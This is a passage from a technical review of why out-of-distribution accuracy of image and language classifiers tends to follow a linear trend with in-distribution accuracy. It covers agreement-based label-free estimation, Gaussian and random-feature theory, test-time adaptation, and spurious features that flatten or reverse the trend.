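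A collection of models can be perfectly linear and violate both conditions. For example, suppose three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the shift doubles the size of the two groups that separate them. The accuracies could then become 50%, 70% and 90%. These points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2, but δ₂ must be about 1. The line stays straight because both groups grow by the same factor, whereas closeness requires each factor to be near 1.

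Similar errors aren't necessary for the trend either. In the skill–difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, models err independently if all examples in a distribution are equally difficult. Two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% then have a dominance probability of 0.12. If a shift makes every example harder by the same amount, all the models still fall on one probit line.

Mania and Sra found a violation in their own data. Recht and colleagues supplied 67 ImageNet models, including three Fisher vector classifiers, an older kind of image model. Mania and Sra left out one of these three. It lies near the line like the others, and its dominance probabilities are unremarkable, but including it adds 12,870 groups of three models, of which 666 break the closeness limits, 195 of them by a wide margin. Omitting it therefore makes the two distributions look closer than they are for the full collection.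 The argument can still hold in such cases, because some groups can keep a model near the line even if others break the limits. Nobody knows why this classifier's groups change so much.

The account also doesn't help much in predicting whether a new shift will preserve the trend. Measuring closeness requires labels for the shifted data, and anyone who has those labels can plot the accuracies directly. The constants depend on the models too, so adding a new kind of model may change them even if the data stay the same.

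Mania and Sra do not settle whether models make similar errors because of their training data, their type or something else. They guess that CLIP is dissimilar to earlier models, which would allow it to depart from the trend line of those models. If shared training data is the main cause of similar errors, the similarity condition should fail more often as people plot models from different sources together.

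### Checking the trend without labels

Measuring agreement instead of similarity may remove the need for labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured the agreement between two models, the share of inputs that both assign to the same class. Unlike similarity, agreement doesn't depend on the correct answer. If two models misclassify an input but choose different classes, they are similar on that input in Mania and Sra's sense, but they disagree.

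Baek and colleagues plotted ID agreement against OOD agreement, on probit scales, for many pairs of neural networks. The agreements followed a tight line when, and only when, the accuracies did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
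| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.974 | 0.766 | 0.974 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite) | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife) | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue) | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

The match is close but not exact. The difference between the slopes is statistically significant on CIFAR-10.2. It is not significant for the other five tight lines, but that test used random subsets of only ten models, which makes small differences hard to detect. The table also includes only two shifts on which the trend fails, so it is weak evidence that agreement will reveal a failure.

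If the lines coincide, one can estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled data by fitting a line to the agreements and applying it to a model's ID accuracy. For ResNet-152, whose ID accuracy is 0.782 in probits, the ImageNetV2 agreement line (slope 0.972, intercept −0.274) gives 0.972 × 0.782 − 0.274 = 0.486. That is an accuracy of 68.7%, compared with the measured 67.0%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the OOD agreement of each pair of models and solves for all the accuracies together, which requires at least three models. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on the satellite images, but 5.5 on the tissue images and 5.0 on the wildlife photographs. The models can also be checkpoints saved during a single training run, for which the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

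None of this follows from Mania and Sra's proposition, which concerns correct answers, or from a linear trend in accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that nearest neighbours, random forests and other classical models lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks on the foggy images, but their agreement lines have different slopes. Theoretical work on why the accuracy and agreement lines might coincide deals with Gaussian data models.

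Agreement between models also can't reveal a shift that changes the correct labels but leaves the inputs as they were, because every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. The agreements then lie on the diagonal whatever has happened to the accuracies. Using the method therefore means assuming that the shift isn't of this kind, and unlabelled data can't confirm that.

### Later tests of agreement

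*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied classifiers lightly fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, such as CLIP for images or GPT-2 for text. The classifiers differed in the random starting values of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used. Only varying the starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the classifiers agreed almost as often after the shift as before it, so the method overestimated their accuracy after the shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random starting values, 37% with reordered data and 36% with different subsets.

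Copies that have barely moved from the same pretrained weights are too similar for the label-free check. Accuracy drops under the shift, so agreement must drop too for the lines to match, but these copies keep making the same mistakes. The check requires errors that differ enough to show up as disagreement, whereas Mania and Sra's argument requires similar errors. For ResNet-18 networks trained at length from scratch, any of the three sources of variation produced enough disagreement.

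*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also found matching accuracy and agreement lines for linear classifiers on CLIP features, so the effect extends beyond networks trained end to end. Language models fine-tuned for question answering, including GPT, OPT and Llama models, shared one accuracy line with a matching agreement line. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo, tested without fine-tuning, showed only weak correlations in both accuracy and agreement.

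The same experiments cast some doubt on a weak correlation in agreement as a warning sign, because it makes the line untrustworthy but does not always mean a large error. Shifts where the R² of agreement was 0.95 or lower were excluded as unsuitable for the method. On several of these shifts the estimates were useless, with errors above 50% for noisy or blurred ImageNet images. But on the Camelyon17 tissue images, where the R² was only 0.59, ALine-D's error was 10%, lower than the 14% on the satellite images that had passed the filter.

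*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, tests how well ten methods of predicting OOD performance rank models on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models in total. The agreement method had a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets, including 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.97 on photographs of objects in unusual settings. It did much worse on iWildCam (0.51) and ImageNet-A (0.20), and on Camelyon17 the correlation was −0.64, so it tended to rank better models below worse ones.

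A high rank correlation doesn't establish that the two lines match, since a method can rank models correctly and still get every accuracy wrong. The low values also don't show whether the agreements themselves were scattered, which is what a user without labels would have to rely on.

In three of the nine failures, Yu and colleagues tested models only on the subgroup where the models do worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair correlates with being female in the training data, but the test images mostly show blond men. The agreement method's correlation was 0.16 on CelebA and −0.53 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. To check whether testing on subgroups was itself the cause, Yu and colleagues split another dataset, PACS, by type of object, which introduces no strong spurious correlation. The method's correlations there were between 0.68 and 0.92.

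## What breaks the trend in Gaussian and random-feature models?

Skill, difficulty and similarity of errors all describe how models perform on examples, so they can be measured only by testing the models. A third approach starts from the data. If the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the classifier is simple enough, one can calculate its accuracy before and after a shift, and work out which shifts keep all classifiers on one line. This setting is less realistic, because photographs are not Gaussian.

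### A line with slope α/γ

Miller and colleagues prove their theorem for a task with two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers with mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and every coordinate has independent normal noise of variance σ². A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

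ID accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖)).

ID accuracy in probits is therefore θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖), which depends on θ only through its angle with μ. This angle plays the same role as the single skill in the skill–difficulty model.

The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation of the noise to γσ. Here α, β and γ are positive constants, and Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. Substituting the new values gives

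OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

Without the last term, every classifier would lie on a line through the origin with slope α/γ. The slope falls if the class means move closer together (α below 1) or the noise grows (γ above 1).

The last term is the deviation from the line. It contains the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. A classifier trained only on ID data can't depend on Δ, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The cosine is typically about 1/√d, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds z is at most 2exp(−dz²/2). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for z gives Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

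deviation ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. The typical deviation is then 0.05 probits, and the limit at 95% probability is 0.14. Dividing δ by 100 makes the limit cover a hundred classifiers at once and raises it only to 0.20. With 1,000 dimensions and the same constants, the typical deviation would be 0.5 probits, and the line would be hard to see.

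In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although they are nonlinear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The theorem does not reproduce every measured line. It implies that a classifier with 50% accuracy before the shift still has about 50% afterwards, so the line on probit axes should pass close to the origin. In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, the random-feature classifier and the best network each lose about 0.45 probits, so the line through them misses the origin. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, 50% accuracy is far above chance, and a two-class theory can't be expected to get the intercept right.

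### Shifts that depend on the classifier

The 1/√d factor disappears if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. Suppose an adversary who knows θ chooses Δ = cθ/‖θ‖, with c between −1 and 1. The term θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ then equals c, and the deviation is βc/(γσ) in any number of dimensions.

Miller and colleagues simulated this by picking one classifier and setting c = −0.03, which lowers its OOD accuracy by 0.47 probits according to the formula. A random Δ more than thirty times as long typically changes accuracy by only about a ninth as much. If the chosen classifier had 84% ID accuracy, its accuracy after the shift would be 59% instead of the 76% on the line. The other classifiers' accuracies change less, by amounts that depend on how similar their weights are to the chosen classifier's, so the points scatter.

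Real adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, have a similar effect. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist a standard attack. These networks had 91% accuracy on ordinary images and about 65% under the attack. Networks without such training can be just as accurate on ordinary images but have only 0 to 10% accuracy under attack. ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because one ResNet-50 misclassified them, is a milder case.

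Independence can also fail in a way that raises accuracy under shift, if the models have trained on extra data that resemble the shifted distribution. If a shift changes the mean of a spurious feature that many classifiers use, Δ is not a random direction relative to any of those classifiers.

### Noise with the wrong covariance

The other assumption to relax is that the noise is equally strong in every coordinate. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs within each class, and Σ′ the covariance matrix after the shift, with the class means unchanged. The variance of θᵀx within a class is then θᵀΣθ, and

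ID probit = θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)

OOD probit = θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣ′θ).

Dividing one by the other removes μ. All classifiers lie on a single line through the origin exactly when

θᵀΣ′θ/θᵀΣθ

is the same for every classifier θ in the collection. (Classifiers at exactly 50% sit at the origin whatever their ratio.) If the collection contains every possible linear classifier, Σ′ must be a multiple of Σ. A smaller collection may satisfy the condition under many other shifts.

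Adding independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate makes the ratio 1 + s²‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ. If Σ has different variances in different directions, this ratio depends on the direction of the classifier's weight vector θ. It is larger when θ lies mostly in low-variance directions, where the added noise increases the variance by a larger factor.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 coordinates. The noise variance was 1/2 in 490 of them and 1/200 in the other 10. The shift added 1/8 to the variance of every coordinate. The class mean was a random vector of length 1, so the 10 low-noise coordinates typically account for 10/500 = 0.02 of its squared length.

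The accuracies below follow from these settings by arithmetic; Miller and colleagues do not report them. For a group of coordinates with equal variance v, the best classifier has a probit accuracy of √(m/v), where m is the group's share of the squared length of the mean. For the best classifier on the quiet coordinates, probit accuracy falls from √(0.02/0.005) = 2 to √(0.02/0.13) = 0.39. For the best classifier on the other 490, it falls from √(0.98/0.5) = 1.4 to √(0.98/0.625) = 1.25. The table also gives the best classifiers on all 500 coordinates.

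| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the 10 quiet coordinates | 98% | 65% |
| Best on the other 490 | 92% | 89% |
| Best ID classifier on all 500 | 99% | 72% |
| Best OOD classifier on all 500 | 94% | 91% |

The added noise multiplies the variance by 26 in the quiet coordinates but only by 1.25 in the others. Classifiers that use only quiet coordinates therefore lie on a line with slope 1/√26 ≈ 0.20, and those that use only the others lie on a line with slope 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. Plotted together, the two groups would appear to break the trend.

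The last two classifiers in the table belong to one family, in which each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by the sum of its variance and λ. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would learn these weights from unlimited data, with λ as the strength of the penalty. The best ID classifier has λ = 0, and the best OOD classifier has λ = 1/8, the variance of the added noise. Between these values, a stronger penalty always lowers ID accuracy and raises OOD accuracy, so the trend within the family is negative.

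So a negative trend can occur without a spurious feature or any change in which label is correct. As in the model with two skills, the shift changes the relative weight of two abilities. Here, they are using the quiet coordinates well and using the other coordinates well.

In the simulation, the classifiers with high OOD accuracy had a stronger penalty on the squared weights. Penalising the absolute values of the weights didn't help. Elsewhere in their appendix, Miller and colleagues give the added variance as the average of the original variances, which is about 0.49 rather than 1/8. With that larger variance, the accuracy of the best classifier on the quiet coordinates would fall to 58%, and that of the best classifier on the other coordinates would fall to 84%.

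### A test on CIFAR-10

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so images vary more in their broad patterns than in fine detail. Independent noise in every pixel should therefore break the trend, while noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve it. Miller and colleagues tested one collection of CIFAR-10 models on both kinds of noise at similar strength. R² was 0.44 with the independent noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

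This is the best evidence for the Gaussian account, because the experiment came from the theory and only the covariance of the noise changed. But a steeper line would also raise R², so the increase alone doesn't mean that the points moved closer to the line. The models also included deep networks, for which pixel covariance may not be what matters. The R² of 0.93 is still below the 0.990 for fog, even though nobody designed the fog to match the images' covariance.

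Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why fog or a new image source preserves the trend while independent noise destroys it. It also doesn't explain their observation that many corruptions give a cleaner line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### Squared error in random-feature models

Related theoretical work covers models with more parameters than training examples, which include many neural networks. Most of its results are about squared error in regression, where the label is a number. Squared error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value, and results about it don't necessarily hold for accuracy.

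*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a two-layer network with random first-layer weights. Each first-layer unit computes one "random feature", and training fits only the second-layer weights, which combine these features. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the rule for the labels. The results hold in the limit where the number of training examples n, the number of features N and the input dimension all grow in proportion.

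If the number of features N exceeds the number of training examples n and training uses no regularisation, the model interpolates, and OOD squared error is an exact linear function of ID squared error as N varies. This is because both errors depend on N only through t = n/(N − n). For example, suppose ID error is 0.2 + 0.1t and OOD error is 0.5 + 0.3t. With twice as many features as examples, t = 1 and the errors are 0.3 and 0.8. With eleven times as many, t = 0.1 and they are 0.21 and 0.53. The errors for every N above n lie on the same line, which has slope 3.

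The slope can't be negative, so a larger model that does better in-distribution never does worse after the shift. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a "hard" shift and at most 1 for an "easy" one. A hard shift moves variance into directions where the training inputs varied little and the model therefore learned least. Many shifts are neither, because they help in some directions and hurt in others.

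Tripuraneni and colleagues see the same pattern in ImageNet accuracies, where the slope is above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images that people recognise easily. This supports the theorem only loosely, because the slope of an accuracy plot depends on its axes, as the CIFAR-10 results showed, and the theorem isn't about accuracy.

The linear trend disappears when there are fewer features than training examples, and the relation can then be highly nonlinear. Regularisation disrupts the trend less. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved that with a ridge penalty the squared errors stay within a bounded distance of the line, and that this distance shrinks to zero as the penalty does. The guarantee is weakest when there are only slightly more features than training examples.

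The models in these theorems differ only in their number of features. Miller and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, included classifiers with different penalties, and changing the penalty produces the negative trend in the arithmetic above.

### Disagreement in squared error

Lee and colleagues mainly study disagreement, which they define as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. If disagreement follows the same line as squared error, that would justify estimating OOD error without labels. Whether it does depends on what the two models share.

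| The two models have | Relation of ID to OOD disagreement |
|---|---|
| different random features, different training data | exact line |
| different random features, same training data | exact line through zero |
| same random features, different training data | no line |

These results require more features than examples (N > n) and no regularisation. A ridge penalty makes the two exact lines approximate, and with fewer features than examples none of the three relations is linear. Lightly fine-tuned classifiers showed a similar pattern, in which the agreement method worked when the random starting values were varied but not when the training data was, although those experiments measured accuracy.

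When disagreement follows a line, that line has the same slope as the error line but can have a different intercept. If the intercepts differ, an estimate of OOD error from disagreement alone would be wrong by the same amount for every model.

Lee and colleagues also trained random-feature models on 1,000 real images, with 3,000 to 49,000 features. Disagreement between models trained on the same data followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and the Camelyon17 tissue images. Squared error showed no clear line on Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17. A user without labels could have measured only disagreement, and would have wrongly assumed from its line that error on those two datasets followed one too.

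Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which disagreement can't detect. This explanation is plausible for tissue from another hospital but less obvious for Tiny ImageNet with artificial fog. Fog doesn't change what an image shows, though it may change how well a simple model can predict the label from the pixels.

### Why accuracy can stay predictable when squared error doesn't

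*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) treats both measures in one framework. Its collection of models is broader, containing linear models trained with any ridge penalty strength, any number of examples, different amounts of label noise and any of a wide class of loss functions.

In high dimensions, all this variety reduces to two numbers. The learned weights are a times the true weights plus c times random noise, restricted to the directions in which the training inputs vary. In the simplest version of the theorem, the training inputs vary equally in all of those directions. A shift then has two main effects. It multiplies the contribution of the true weights to the variance of the prediction by γ and the contribution of the noise by κ. (This γ is not the one in Theorem 1.)

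Squared error depends on a and c separately. In suitable units and leaving out a constant, ID error is (1 − a)² + c² and OOD error is γ(1 − a)² + κc². Suppose γ = 1 and κ = 5. A model that shrinks the true weights but has no noise, with (1 − a)² = 0.1 and c = 0, has an error of 0.1 on both distributions. A second model, with a = 1 and c² = 0.1, also has an ID error of 0.1, but its OOD error is 0.5. LeJeune and colleagues prove that OOD squared error is an increasing function of ID squared error only if γ = κ. The relation is then linear.

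A classifier uses only the sign of its output, so doubling all its weights changes nothing, and its accuracy depends only on the ratio c/a. Both accuracies therefore rise and fall together even when γ and κ differ. If the shift adds no directions that were absent from training,

tan(π × OOD error) = √(κ/γ) × tan(π × ID error).

With κ/γ = 5, this formula gives:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
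| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 97.8% |

LeJeune and colleagues note that the curve closely resembles the probit lines in Miller and colleagues' experiments, but they prove the match for the probit of twice the error. On ordinary probit axes, the slope in this example is about 0.78 between the first two rows and 1.12 between the last two, so the points lie on a gentle curve.

If the shifted data vary in directions that never occurred in training, OOD accuracy levels off below 100%. In one of LeJeune and colleagues' simulations, the training inputs occupied 90% of all directions, the shifted inputs occupied 80%, and 70% were common to both. Even a classifier with perfect ID accuracy would misclassify about 11% of the shifted data.

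The relation between ID and OOD accuracy holds for a range of training methods, but it is more fragile than that suggests. If the penalty applies to the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, LeJeune and colleagues can guarantee the relation only for γ = κ. It also fails for the logistic and hinge losses, which developers often minimise in place of the error rate. These losses did not rise together on the two distributions even when only a varied. Choosing a model by its ID loss can therefore be misleading even when choosing it by ID accuracy would not be.

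Models with different features can follow different curves. LeJeune and colleagues trained several deep networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set of digits. The formula fitted each network well throughout training, except for a ResNet-50, but the constants differed between networks. For object detectors, they found a roughly linear relation between squared errors in locating objects on two photograph collections. They think the line for regression depends on how much the directions in which the features vary overlap between the two distributions, while the line for classification depends on how the shift rescales the features.

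### Agreement needs more than accuracy does

The squared-error theory does not explain why agreement and accuracy so often share both slope and intercept in classification. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, used Miller and colleagues' two Gaussian classes and measured ordinary accuracy and agreement. They considered only shifts that rescale the mean and the noise, so every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line with slope m = α/γ.

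Agreement between two classifiers depends on their probit accuracies and on a similarity score ρ, the correlation between their outputs within a class. The shift multiplies both probits by m and leaves ρ unchanged. The resulting agreement has no simple formula, so Baek and colleagues searched numerically for the combinations that keep it within 0.05 probits of the accuracy line. The following examples are calculated with m = 0.5.

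| ID accuracy of both classifiers | ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement on the accuracy line | Actual OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.25 | 76.6% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| 84% | 0 | 73.3% | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% | 58.5% | 66.7% |

Agreement is close to the accuracy line in the first and third rows and far from it in the others, although the accuracies fit that line perfectly in every row. The agreement and accuracy lines therefore match only when typical pairs of classifiers have suitable values of ρ.

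Baek and colleagues found typical values of ρ by modelling a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random starting vector. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly perpendicular, and ρ depends almost entirely on how far each has been trained. With their settings, two classifiers at 84% accuracy have ρ ≈ 0.25, as in the first row. If a few directions hold most of the variance, two random vectors can produce similar outputs by chance, so ρ varies widely and agreement scatters even though accuracy doesn't. The agreement trend holds over a wider range of ρ when the shift is small.

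Baek and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, when accuracy deviates from the line, agreement must deviate too, by an amount that grows with accuracy's deviation. This rules out, in that setting, what Lee and colleagues found for squared error on tissue images, where agreement followed a straight line but accuracies were scattered. But Baek and colleagues assume that α is positive, which excludes a shift that swaps the two classes, and agreement can't detect such a swap.

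### Restoring the line by adapting the models

If a shift breaks the trend because it does more than rescale the data, one remedy is to change how the models represent the data. Test-time adaptation does this by adjusting a trained network using unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution. The BN_Adapt method recalculates the means and variances that the network uses to standardise its internal features. TENT also tunes the standardisation to make predictions more confident.

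In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven test-time adaptation methods on nine kinds of shift. On the four shifts with the weakest trends, R² was 0.4 or lower before adaptation and rose sharply after it. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, adaptation with TENT reduced the average error of accuracy estimates made without labels from 12.0% to 2.3%.

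On ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, where the trend was already strong, it stayed strong whether adaptation raised or lowered OOD accuracy, so the trend does not seem to result from better accuracy. Models adapted with different learning rates and batch sizes also fell on one line, so developers could choose these settings without labels.

To explain the effect, Kim and colleagues compared the features in the last layer before the output on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. If the shift only rescales these features, their class means should point in the same direction in both datasets, and their covariance matrices should be the same up to a scale factor. For both the means and the covariances, a cosine similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

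| Models (various architectures) | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Predicted slope α/γ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TENT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The agreement between predicted and fitted slopes is impressive because the predicted slope comes from the features, not the accuracies. The similarity of the covariances is weaker evidence, since directions with large variance dominate it. In Miller and colleagues' 500-coordinate simulation, the cosine similarity between the two covariance matrices works out to 0.9996, yet the low-variance coordinates break the linear trend. A cosine similarity of 0.97 therefore can't establish that θᵀΣ′θ/θᵀΣθ is nearly the same for all classifiers.

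The theorem also applies only to classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each network in the experiment has its own. For all the networks to lie on one line, α/γ has to be similar in each of them. The Gaussian theory doesn't explain why it would be, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that their explanation is complete.

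## When do spurious features make the trend flat or negative?

Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover shifts in spurious features, because the direction of such a shift is related to the classifiers. A spurious feature predicts the label in-distribution, but its relation to the label changes under the shift. For example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass helps identify cows until the photographs shift to cows on sand. Classifiers learn to use the grass because it predicts the label, so the shift reduces accuracy most for those that rely on it most. If these classifiers also have the highest ID accuracy, the trend can flatten or turn negative.

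### Two features and one weight

Suppose two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, and a classifier receives a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature is y plus standard normal noise in both distributions. The spurious feature is y plus independent standard normal noise in-distribution, but r·y plus noise under the shift. With r = 1 there is no shift. With r = 0.5 the spurious feature is less informative, with r = 0 it carries no information, and with r = −1 it points to the wrong class.

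The classifier predicts the sign of the core feature plus w times the spurious feature. For class 1, this sum has a mean of 1 + w in-distribution, a mean of 1 + rw under the shift, and a standard deviation of √(1 + w²) in both cases, so

ID probit = (1 + w)/√(1 + w²)

OOD probit = (1 + rw)/√(1 + w²).

| Spurious weight w | ID accuracy | OOD, r = 0.5 | OOD, r = 0 | OOD, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
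| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

As w goes from 0 to 1, ID accuracy always rises. OOD accuracy falls throughout when r = −1. It also falls when r = 0, so the trend can be negative even if the feature isn't reversed. A feature with r = 0 adds nothing to the mean of the sum, but its noise still raises the standard deviation.

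The slope of the trend on the probit axes comes from differentiating both formulas with respect to w and dividing:

slope = (r − w)/(1 − w).

For weights w between 0 and 1, the slope is positive when w is below r and negative when it is above r. With r = 0.5, OOD accuracy peaks at w = 0.5 and then declines slightly, so a collection of classifiers whose weights all lie close to 0.5 would show a nearly flat trend. If r is between 0 and 1, the feature still helps under the shift, but classifiers trained to maximise ID accuracy give it more weight than is optimal for OOD accuracy.

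The best weight is 1 in-distribution and r under the shift. Between these two values, any change in w that raises accuracy on one distribution lowers it on the other, so the trend is negative. Above w = 1, more weight lowers accuracy on both, so the trend is positive again. Two classifiers on opposite sides of the ID optimum can therefore have equal ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. For example, w = 1/3 and w = 3 both give 90% ID accuracy, but when r = 0 their OOD accuracies are 83% and 62%. If a collection includes both kinds of classifier, a plot of OOD against ID accuracy will look scattered.

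This example violates only one of Mania and Sra's two conditions. The classifiers make similar errors, as the conditions require. On just 2.7% of in-distribution examples, the less accurate classifier, which uses only the core feature (w = 0), is right and the equal-weight classifier (w = 1) is wrong. That dominance probability is well within the range measured on ImageNet. The violation is that the shift enlarges this group of examples too much. With r = 0, the group grows to 13.2%, whereas under the ImageNetV2 constants it could grow to only about 5%.

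### The same shift with different models

Now keep w at 1 and add a nuisance feature, a third number that is standard normal noise in both distributions and has nothing to do with the label. Let the models differ only in their weight u on it. The nuisance feature adds u² to the variance, which gives

ID probit = 2/√(2 + u²)

OOD probit = (1 + r)/√(2 + u²).

The ratio of the two is (1 + r)/2 for every u, so on probit axes all the models lie exactly on a line through the origin with that slope.

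| Nuisance weight u | ID accuracy | OOD, r = 0.5 | OOD, r = 0 | OOD, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 64% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 79% | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 81% | 72% | 50% |
| 0 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

With r = 0, the slope is 0.5, although the same shift gave a negative trend when the models differed in w. The trends differ because reducing u removes noise from both distributions, whereas raising w replaces one source of information with another. With r = −1, the slope is zero and OOD accuracy stays at 50% regardless of in-distribution accuracy. In this collection, the trend turns negative only if r is below −1, which makes the reversed feature a stronger clue than the core feature.

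If the models share another value of w, the slope is (1 + rw)/(1 + w). With r = 0, models that ignore the spurious feature (w = 0) lie on a line with slope 1, and models that give it equal weight (w = 1) lie on a line with slope 0.5. Groups of models that rely on a spurious feature to different degrees can therefore follow separate straight lines.

Real collections presumably differ in both w and u, since a model that has learned from more data should give less weight to irrelevant inputs and may also have picked up more spurious ones. Suppose r = 0 and a model moves from w = 0.5 and u = 2 to w = 1 and u = 0. ID accuracy rises from 74% to 92%, and OOD accuracy rises from 67% to 76%. The trend is positive even though the model has doubled its relative reliance on the spurious feature. If u had fallen to 0 while w stayed at 0.5, OOD accuracy would have been 81%. A positive trend is therefore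 poor evidence that better models rely less on spurious features.

### A theorem about adding a spurious feature

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that one more spurious feature can lower a model's ID error while raising its OOD error. Their theorem concerns squared error in linear regression. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and each spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label:

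spurious feature = label + α × noise.

The shift changes α and leaves everything else alone. The feature never reverses and just becomes a more or less reliable copy.

The theorem compares two regressions, one on a set of features and one on the same set plus another spurious feature. Both use the weights that minimise squared error on the ID distribution, as if the training data were unlimited. Adding the feature must lower ID error, because the regression could ignore it and the feature contains new information. The theorem also assumes that certain projections of the features are nonzero, which excludes features that the regression would never use.

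Teney and colleagues split the change in OOD error into three terms. One is always positive and grows with the square of the change in α². If it outweighs the other two, OOD error rises.

Suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, and the label is that feature plus noise of variance 1. Regression on the core feature alone has an error of 1 in both distributions. If we add a spurious feature with α = 1 in distribution, the best prediction is the average of the two features. Its ID error is 0.5, and its OOD error is (1 + α²)/4, where α takes its shifted value. OOD error exceeds 1 when α² is above 3, and it is 2.5 when α = 3.

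The theorem requires the change in α² to be "sufficiently large", but the threshold depends on properties of the shifted data, so it can't be determined before the shift occurs. The condition covers only the size of the change, although the direction also matters. If α falls to 0 in the example, the spurious feature becomes a perfect copy and OOD error drops to 0.25.

The proof also has a weak step, which relies on a claim from earlier work that each eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix (roughly, the variance along one of its main axes) changes by exactly as much as one feature's α². In the example, α² rises by 8 when α goes from 1 to 3, but the two eigenvalues rise by 7.7 and 0.3 instead of 8 and 0. Some terms in the printed theorem also have the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the argument because the condition bounds their absolute value.

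Even with an exact proof, the theorem wouldn't establish a negative trend in accuracy, because it compares two models and a trend involves many. It doesn't show whether the models would lie near a line, or what would happen if they also differed in how much noise they had learned. Teney and colleagues state that the result also holds for classification, but they prove it only for squared error.

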